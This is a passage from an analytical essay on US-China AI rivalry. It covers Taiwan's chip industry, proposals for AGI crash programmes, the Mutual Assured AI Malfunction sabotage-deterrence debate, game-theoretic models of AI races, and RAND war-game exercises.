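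On any of these measures, most of the industry will stay in Taiwan for years. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects the island to hold 70 to 80 per cent of TSMC's capacity in 2035 (UDN, *龔明鑫：台積電2035年全球產能 台灣仍占7至8成*). After TSMC's latest American pledge in July 2026, the government promised to keep the company's most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). Taiwanese companies may have less choice than ministers imply. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, said of manufacturing abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, 2026).

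As production moves, the United States will need Taiwan less, which weakens whatever protection the shield provides. Goldstein instead fears that TSMC's investment will work like a bribe, giving Americans a larger stake in the island's defence. That could happen while the Phoenix plants still rely on Taiwan for research and packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that even chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for packaging until the site could do it, and that real independence from Taiwan was unlikely before 2030. Once the United States had that independence, the American factories would make it easier for Washington to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

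Each new chip factory in the United States reduces what China could gain by stopping production in Taiwan, so a Chinese government that wanted to deny chips to the United States this way would have to act early. Before the export controls existed, RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) suggested that moving production abroad could give Beijing a short-term incentive to invade.

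The slow pace makes that incentive weaker than it sounds. By Powell's reasoning, rivals can still strike bargains when power shifts slowly, and Kung's forecast implies a very slow shift, with no single year that stands out as China's last chance. The danger would grow if Washington got its 40 per cent within a few years while denying China the chips, since Beijing would lose its leverage over American AI just as it expected the American lead to widen. Moving production gradually and letting Chinese companies keep some stake in what TSMC makes would reduce the pressure on Beijing to act early. But it would also leave the United States dependent on the island for longer, which is the risk Lutnick is trying to end.

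## Racing to superintelligence and the threat of sabotage

Attacking Taiwan would bring China heavy losses and slow American AI only indirectly. A government that feared a rival's lead could instead attack the rival's AI projects directly. It would have the most reason to do this if the rival were trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of mental work. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people at such work, to come before superintelligence. A national effort to build either one first is the boldest acquisition strategy now under discussion.

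### Crash programmes, proposed and real

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was its leading recommendation, and it modelled the programme on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their orders top priority for scarce supplies. The commissioners described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. Their recommendation was only a few lines long, and in it they did not discuss what China might do while the programme was under way.

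President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. In the order, he spoke of furthering America's "technological dominance", but he did not make AGI or superintelligence a goal. Instead, the Energy Department is to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers in one platform and train AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. It hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. That would be a large advantage, but it would build up over years in which rivals could copy much of the work. The plan for AI agents that automate research is the part most like a crash programme, because automated research is also the most likely route to a sudden lead in AI itself.

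American companies, rather than the government, run the race to superintelligence and set its pace. They already spend many times what the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. A US president who wanted to reassure Beijing would have to restrain firms the government does not own, and Chinese officials cannot easily tell a commercial project from a national one.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research institute RAND, includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess what the other has, and that a quicker and more open race would shorten it. Her argument gives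 little support to a new Manhattan Project, which would presumably be secret and so add to the uncertainty. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because competitors skimp on safety and security.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy.

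### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published by three Americans in March 2025, argues that no great power would let a rival finish such a programme. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that a state in sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others, much as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that if the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore want to stop the project whichever outcome they expected. The paper argues that if each power threatened to sabotage any bid for monopoly, the threat would deter all of them from trying.

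"Superintelligence Strategy" named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other with nuclear weapons. The paper also rejected a secret national project, because a data centre big enough to build a superintelligence would be hard to hide or protect.

The proposed escalation ladder starts with spying and rises through covert interference to open attacks on facilities. Governments would explain it to one another beforehand, so that a rival could read the lower steps as warnings and stop. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for decisive advantage. They would also let rivals see enough of their work to avoid panic, and inspections would gradually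 replace espionage. MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy, alongside competing hard in AI and keeping advanced chips and dangerous systems away from terrorists.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction in this argument from a recommendation. The prediction is that China would turn to sabotage because it would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, and that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries should advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should help bring this about. One can accept that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects without wanting them to adopt sabotage as a doctrine.

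That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many critics had taken the comparison with nuclear weapons too literally. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM could therefore work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. MAIM's proposers had blurred this difference in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version for general readers, by writing that a destabilising project must "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for only some years, until states can agree on something they can verify.

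Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) call the sabotage it threatens pre-emptive, but most of it would be preventive. MAIM does address the commitment problem behind preventive attacks. If a rising state leaves its data centres exposed to sabotage, its rival can keep it from gaining the strength it might later exploit, and so has less reason to start a war now. This works only if the data centres stay exposed and the rival can tell when to act.

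### Would superintelligence be decisive?

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appears earlier, doubts that any form of AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now that North Korea has nuclear weapons, nobody can safely invade it, and enormous American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. If a vast lead in wealth and arms gives the United States so little control over North Korea, AGI would have to do something quite different to give it control over China.

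To overcome nuclear deterrence, superintelligence would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against those that survived. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. If there were 300 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only about 5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent each, it would still have about a one in four chance of missing at least one. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not know whether 99.9 was the right figure. The defender could also add decoys, choose routes at random and find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

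Nuclear weapons also change what happens in a crisis. Fearon compares war without them to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. China could still do this in a dispute over Taiwan, even if the United States led in AI.

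Fearon complains that much of the debate grants AGI any power consistent with physics. If AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, for example, no policy would offer protection, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing for such powers would not make sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise speed more than any particular weapon. They expect a state with superhuman AI scientists to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could get so far ahead, as their AI is probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI systems do all the research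 on their successors, a process they call intelligence recursion. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress.

Research at that speed would not produce weapons at the same speed. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be built in factories, and an army then has to settle thousands of small questions about how to use it. Those delays would give a rival time to respond. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. RAND researchers suggested in July 2026 that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they coped better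 with the accidents and disruptions AI causes.

Fearon's case is weaker against limited gains than against conquest. He accepts that a state with a temporary monopoly might improve its targeting and disable an opponent's communications, which could help it take or hold territory that the other side valued less than its survival. He mentions a Chinese attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. He also expects states that doubt their nuclear deterrent to build more weapons and adopt riskier postures, much as the Soviet Union planned to do if the Strategic Defense Initiative went ahead.

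Leaders may believe a decisive lead is possible even if it is not. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same volume that beliefs about AGI matter more to peace than the pace of progress. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports exercises in which the participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. MAIM can therefore operate even if superintelligence would not be decisive, but a government might then risk war to prevent a decisive lead that was never possible.

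### Could a rival see it coming?

Sabotage has to come after a project becomes threatening and before it succeeds. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then at RAND, objected to MAIM on this ground in a commentary published the same month as the original paper. They saw no obvious threshold for acting and doubted that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. Jason Ross Arnold similarly warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would have trouble observing one another's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them.

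Even good intelligence would raise many false alarms about a rare event. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is bidding for superintelligence, and that analysts detect 90 per cent of real bids but also report a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would correctly report 45 bids and wrongly report 95. A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If it waited for more certainty, it would launch fewer mistaken attacks, but it might act too late to stop a real bid.

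Nuclear deterrence has a clearer red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and Wildeford lists this among the things that make it work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it does not meet them as it stands.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their red line is intelligence recursion. They also deny that red lines must be exact. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce rules that require people to act "reasonably". David Abecassis had objected that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react, but Hendrycks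 and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

The laboratories' claims in 2026 make recursion look less like a clear threshold. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Hendrycks and Khoja's definition covers only research that needs no people at all. A rival that waited for 100 per cent might act too late, but one that acted at 26 per cent would be attacking a company's everyday work, and there is no obvious point in between at which to act.

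These companies published their figures voluntarily, which gives foreign governments an unusual view of American progress. But rivals cannot check the figures, and a company could stop publishing them just as they became most alarming.

Inspection could help. Brundage points out that chips can do only a finite number of calculations a second and that few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country used most of its computing power, leaving less unexplained. He accepts that outsiders cannot tell from a data centre's visible signs alone whether it is doing civilian or military work.

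Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about controlling AI directly. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look nearly the same, which makes cheating easy, and any inspection intrusive enough to catch it would reveal commercial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would build recognisable differences into military systems, such as separate hardware. In Jervis's terms, it would try to make dangerous and harmless technology distinguishable. The cartel would do less about a race to superintelligence, because the system a rival most feared might be a civilian one that a company built for research.

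### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt leading AI projects because the data centres are very large and hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Protecting all of this would take years and divert money from the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disagree because they think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

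The two estimates partly concern different goals. Interrupting one project for a few months is much easier than preventing a large country from building advanced AI at all. But a saboteur who only interrupts projects may have to attack repeatedly, and the victim learns from each attack. Mueller also argues that the United States would be harder to sabotage than China, because its AI industry is large and varied, whereas China's is more centrally controlled. The malfunction would not be mutual if only one side could be stopped.

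Sabotage that works might still not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its programme loses the same thing as a state that suffers an attack, namely the programme. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the programme costs 10, and it will succeed unless a rival stops it. Racing pays if

100 × (1 − s) > 10,

where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The government will therefore race unless s is at least 90 per cent. Now suppose that a sabotaged state also suffers a separate punishment of 50. Racing then pays only if 100 × (1 − s) − 50 × s > 10, and the threat deters once s reaches 60 per cent. Punishment makes a less reliable threat good enough, but it brings back retaliation, which Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need.

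They answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If rivals threatened the most severe sabotage against the riskiest methods, particularly recursion, the state might choose safer ones. If it ignored every warning and fortified its project anyway, other states would recognise its determination to race. But a state may also fortify because it fears sabotage, so a rival could mistake a frightened state for an ambitious one, as in the spiral model.

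AI is also changing the means of attack and defence. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattack in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Such a model could help a government break into a rival's systems, or help the rival find and repair the same weaknesses first. The state that leads in AI will tend to have the best tools for both attack and defence.

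A state that is falling behind may therefore find sabotage harder every year. Rehman and his colleagues also suggest that a state that reaches superintelligence before an attack arrives could prevent the attack. If the laggard expects this, it has to act while it still can, on weaker evidence than it would like. The exposure to sabotage that was supposed to solve the commitment problem would then be temporary, and the motive for preventive attack would return as that exposure neared its end.

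### Would it stay limited?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that small acts of sabotage would make larger ones unnecessary. Mueller agrees that a subtle or limited attack might carry little risk of a nuclear response. But nobody, including the target government, knows in advance how large an attack would provoke one, so the saboteur would have to guess.

MAIM can stay peaceful only if sabotage is both effective and limited, but Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide or deny may also achieve less. An operation that stopped a national programme for years would probably be large enough for the victim to identify the attacker, and political leaders would then be under pressure to retaliate. An operation that nobody noticed might delay the programme by only a few weeks.

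Hidden attacks also make poor warnings, and the escalation ladder depends on warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, which is true if the only purpose is to stop the project. But a victim who does not know who was responsible, or thinks that a system failed by itself, will not take the sabotage as a warning. If several rivals have a motive, the victim may also punish the wrong one.

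Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI programme in return would not help the leader much. A state losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, outside AI, which would widen the conflict.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people and stay limited. Mueller notes that a state trying to deter attacks can instead put likely targets near civilians, so that any strike looks more likely to escalate. Remote sites make sabotage less deadly, but they may also make it easier for a government to order.

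Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this danger but deny that their proposal causes it. They argue that the prospect of superintelligence would tempt frightened states to attack with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps and constant communication would make the attacks more restrained. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose open war if it could neither steal a rival's systems nor disrupt the rival's work. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the original aggression.

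This reply is partly convincing, because a government that expected to lose everything would look for ways to stop its rival even without a published doctrine. But a public doctrine would also affect governments that did not yet feel that way. To make the threat believable, each would need to prepare attacks on the other's laboratories and networks in peacetime. The rival might discover those preparations and could not be sure that they were meant only for a future superintelligence project. Mazarr therefore regards MAIM as the opposite of the Cold War arrangement it is named after. In his account, the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the normal way to keep order.

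### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he does not expect these promises to count for much alone because the two governments distrust each other. He also wants the United States to watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to damage. It would disperse and harden its AI facilities, improve its cyber defences, and prepare hospitals, power grids and other essential services to keep running through an attack or accident. Much of this would also help against terrorists with AI-designed weapons and AI systems that cause harm on their own, which he thinks are more likely threats than a sudden bid for world power.

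*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a similar idea. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, so rivals would gain little by attacking it, and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons that a rival might develop quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep American leaders' options open afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it. A country has less reason to attack a rival's laboratories if it expects to survive the rival's success.

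Both proposals conflict with MAIM on how far to protect data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors would leave them somewhat exposed to reassure rivals, while Mazarr would disperse and harden them to discourage attack. Mueller notes that no country can fully do both. Hardening a data centre that is about to produce a decisive lead could alarm a rival as much as a missile shield would, even though hardening seems harmless.

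Whether hardening calms or alarms a rival therefore depends on what the rival thinks superintelligence will do. If Fearon and Mazarr are right, and most leaders come to agree with them, resilience protects against attack and sacrifices little. If leaders believe that recursive self-improvement in a rival's AI could leave them helpless within a year, they might see a wave of fortification as the start of a bid for decisive advantage. Mazarr admits that the calm he sees could end if a single dramatic threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. The promise not to attack that he proposes would be least believable in that situation, when a government might most regret having made it.

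Resilience does some good in either case. A cyber defence that works against China also works against criminals, and few of the measures Mazarr recommends would help the United States attack anyone. But resilience is expensive, and the companies that own most American AI would bear the cost and might see little profit in it. Mueller would add two cheaper steps. The United States could talk with China about shared risks, and American officials could exaggerate less about what AGI will do for the winner. He concedes that companies trying to attract investors have more influence over such claims than the government does.

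### What China thinks, and the dialogue of 2026

MAIM was written for American readers, but its prediction depends largely on Chinese fears. The evidence for those fears is thin. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. They expect a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model, and they think freely downloadable Chinese models will win influence abroad.

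China's published plans fit that description. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set targets for the use of AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no deadline for AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek describes AGI as its purpose, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Their plans could influence the government, but companies also talk this way to impress investors and recruits.

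Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let Americans reach AGI first. China could study the result, obtain what it could through espionage and then put the technology to use faster than the United States. Under this strategy, sabotage would make no sense because it would delay the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. None of this proves that they are unworried, since officials who feared a decisive American lead would have good reasons not to say so in public. Their views could also change quickly if a laboratory announced that its AI no longer needed human researchers.

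On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names suggest that Beijing wants to discuss AI more broadly, though it said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November. Their agenda includes "minimum guardrails" for AI.

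An incident channel addresses one of the weakest points in MAIM. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network because of faulty instructions could look just like a deliberate attack, and so could a training run that fails at a suspicious moment. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation if the other government believed it. But neither side could use the channel to prove that it was not close to superintelligence, because the agreement gives inspectors no access to laboratories.

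The two countries would find it easiest to agree on minimum guardrails against dangers they both fear. Fearon thinks they share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, as the Americans and Soviets shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A limit on fully automated AI research would come much closer to MAIM's red line, but it would restrain the American companies that lead in that work more than their Chinese competitors. Each government would also need a way to check what happens inside the other's data centres. American officials would be negotiating this limit while claiming the right to decide how many American chips Chinese companies may rent.

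## War games and formal models of the AI race

No government has yet had to decide whether to let a rival finish building a superintelligence, so researchers study the decision with mathematical models and role-playing exercises. A model shows which assumptions lead to which results, but researchers have to invent the payoffs. In an exercise, real people make the choice, though they know their decisions have no consequences outside it.

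### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of producing a safe AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster if e is 1.

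Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − L, and winning that way is worth almost s − L to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), so the follower will undercut the leader whenever s is greater than L/e. The leader cannot go above that level without losing, so it chooses s = L/e, or full safety if L is at least e. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses full safety if e is 0.2, but if e is 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

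A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but fear more that the other will get it first. In this model, closely matched rivals can take such risks even if neither thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. If e, which measures how bad losing is relative to a catastrophe, is 0.2 and the lead is 0.02, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

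The race can be safer when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between them is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Without this information, a team knows that cutting safety slightly will change the winner only if the two happen to be almost level. A follower that knows the gap can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

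In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries that guesswork about a rival's progress could lead to conflict. In the Armstrong model, which covers only accidents, such guesswork makes teams more careful. So a government that opened its laboratories to prove that it had no secret breakthrough might also reveal that the race was close and encourage both sides to skimp on safety.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They also found that teams cut corners on safety when they learn they are nearly level with a rival, but can be more careful when they learn the gap is wide. Openness should therefore help most when one side is far ahead. If American and Chinese developers are only months apart, as Wildeford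 and Delaney think, greater openness could make the race more dangerous.

### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler model with two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by doing less to reduce risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. When either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for accidents, misuse and the risk of war.

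They give the payoffs only as symbols, so the figures here are invented. A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent. The table shows what one country can expect if the shared cost is 10 and if it is 30.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. At a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate would get only 10 by holding back.

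The result flips when c equals (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 20 in this example. That product is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared danger, c. A greater danger or a smaller prize for coming first can therefore make restraint possible. If c stays at 10 but second place is worth more than 60, the dilemma disappears. The prize may in fact be smaller than many people expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other in war, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, and that policymakers who accepted this would have less incentive to race in secret.

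The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that a second reckless programme adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues say later work could change this assumption. Suppose the shared cost is 30 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets 10 by holding back and nothing by joining in, so both hold back without an agreement. Whether a second programme would add this much danger depends on the kind of danger. Two hurried programmes could cause more accidents than one, but if the main danger comes from the first AGI, the second programme may add little.

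The two countries must also agree about the danger. If the United States puts the shared cost at 10 and China puts it at 30, the Americans will accelerate whatever China does. Chinese leaders who understand this will accelerate as well, since a payoff of 30 is better than one of 10. A single government can therefore start the race by underestimating the risk. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual comparison with nuclear weapons on related grounds, pointing out that building bombs and using them have different payoffs.

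Real programmes last for years, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose that until then each earns 5 a year if both hold back and 4 if both race, and a country that breaks the truce earns 7 in the year it does so. After that, both race for good. With a shared cost of 10 and a one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives in any year, keeping the truce is worth 105 and breaking it about 91. If the chance is one in two, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 65.5. The threat of retaliation no longer deters a breach, because the race will probably end before retaliation does much damage.

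RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, reaches a similar conclusion about inspection. In its model, each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply with a truce, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Verification also becomes less effective as AGI appears closer, because less time is left to punish cheating. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore fail as AGI appears closer, when both governments need it most.

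### When sabotage is one of the moves

In the Abraham model, a country can speed up its own AI development but cannot sabotage its rival's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows sabotage in a game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives both countries the highest economic growth. But in a single round, each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

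An invented example shows what such a result requires. Suppose each economy would grow by 10 if left alone, and a sabotage campaign reduces its sponsor's growth by 1 and its victim's by 4. A government that cares only about its own growth will not sabotage its rival. But if it counts half of its rival's loss as its own gain, it gains 2 and loses 1, so it goes ahead. If both do this, each ends with 10 − 4 − 1 + 2 = 7, less than the 10 it would have had in peace. Sabotage is worthwhile only if a government counts more than a quarter of its rival's loss as a gain. Copeland's great powers, which worry mainly about their relative position, would probably be well above that level.

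Root then adds "wonder weapons", which come with breakthroughs in AGI, as well as repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition can produce restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but Root's results are a reason not to rely on it. Like Fearon's gunslingers, a state that can win with its first blow need not fear punishment later. In a final version, Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to others. These could make cooperation on non-proliferation worthwhile.

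### Does a large lead buy safety?

Some people defend an American lead as a safety measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment, while one only a few months ahead could not.

The Armstrong model supports him on the leader's own behaviour. With e at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. But the leader in that model can use its lead only for safety. Real companies can earn money by finishing sooner, and a government that wants "as large of a lead as possible", in Sullivan's phrase, may not want to give up any of it. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If it overestimates its rival, it will cut corners on safety even when its lead is comfortable.

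The follower, by contrast, chooses no safety at all when e is 1, because it gets nothing if the leader wins. This does no harm in the model, where the leader always stays just far enough ahead to win. In a real race, the follower might win by luck. If it did so one time in ten and nothing else changed, the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.8 would rise from 20 to 28 per cent. That is still far below the 80 per cent risk in the close race, so the possibility of the follower winning weakens the case for a large lead but does not overturn it.

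Sabotage is a more serious problem. With the same prizes of 100 for first place and 20 for second, and neither side accelerating, a follower with a 45 per cent chance of winning expects 56, and one with a 20 per cent chance expects 36. If a strike on the leader's data centres made the race even again, either follower would expect 60, a gain of 4 for the closer follower and 24 for the more distant one. If retaliation and the risk of war reduce the value of a strike by 15, only the more distant follower will attack. A large lead can therefore increase the risk of an attack while reducing the risk of an accident.

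If protecting the leader's projects cut the strike's chance of success to one in two, even the distant follower would expect to gain only 12 and would not attack. A lead that no rival can undo may therefore well be stable. But the leader would usually first pass through a period when its lead was large and its data centres were still exposed, and a rival that could see the protection coming would have most reason to strike then.

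Making defeat less terrible would help with both problems. If second place were worth 70 instead of 20, a strike that was certain to work would gain the distant follower only 9. In the Armstrong model, lower enmity lets the leader choose more safety with the same lead. But this creates a commitment problem, because the leader would have to promise its rival a tolerable future and keep the promise after winning. Sytsma and Moon recommend preparing ways to tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand, and doing so while inspections and punishment can still support the arrangement. For example, a rival that kept to a truce might be guaranteed a share of the benefits.

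### What people did in the exercises

In 2025 RAND published its first report from a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND says the team had run 52 sessions, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The two-hour sessions took more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or about 13 players per session.

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Players had to recommend a course of action to the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have already crossed what it regarded as the threshold for AGI, and asked for direct government support.

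Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also suggested giving those companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Their advice on China depended partly on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or accelerate American work, while those who put safety first were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

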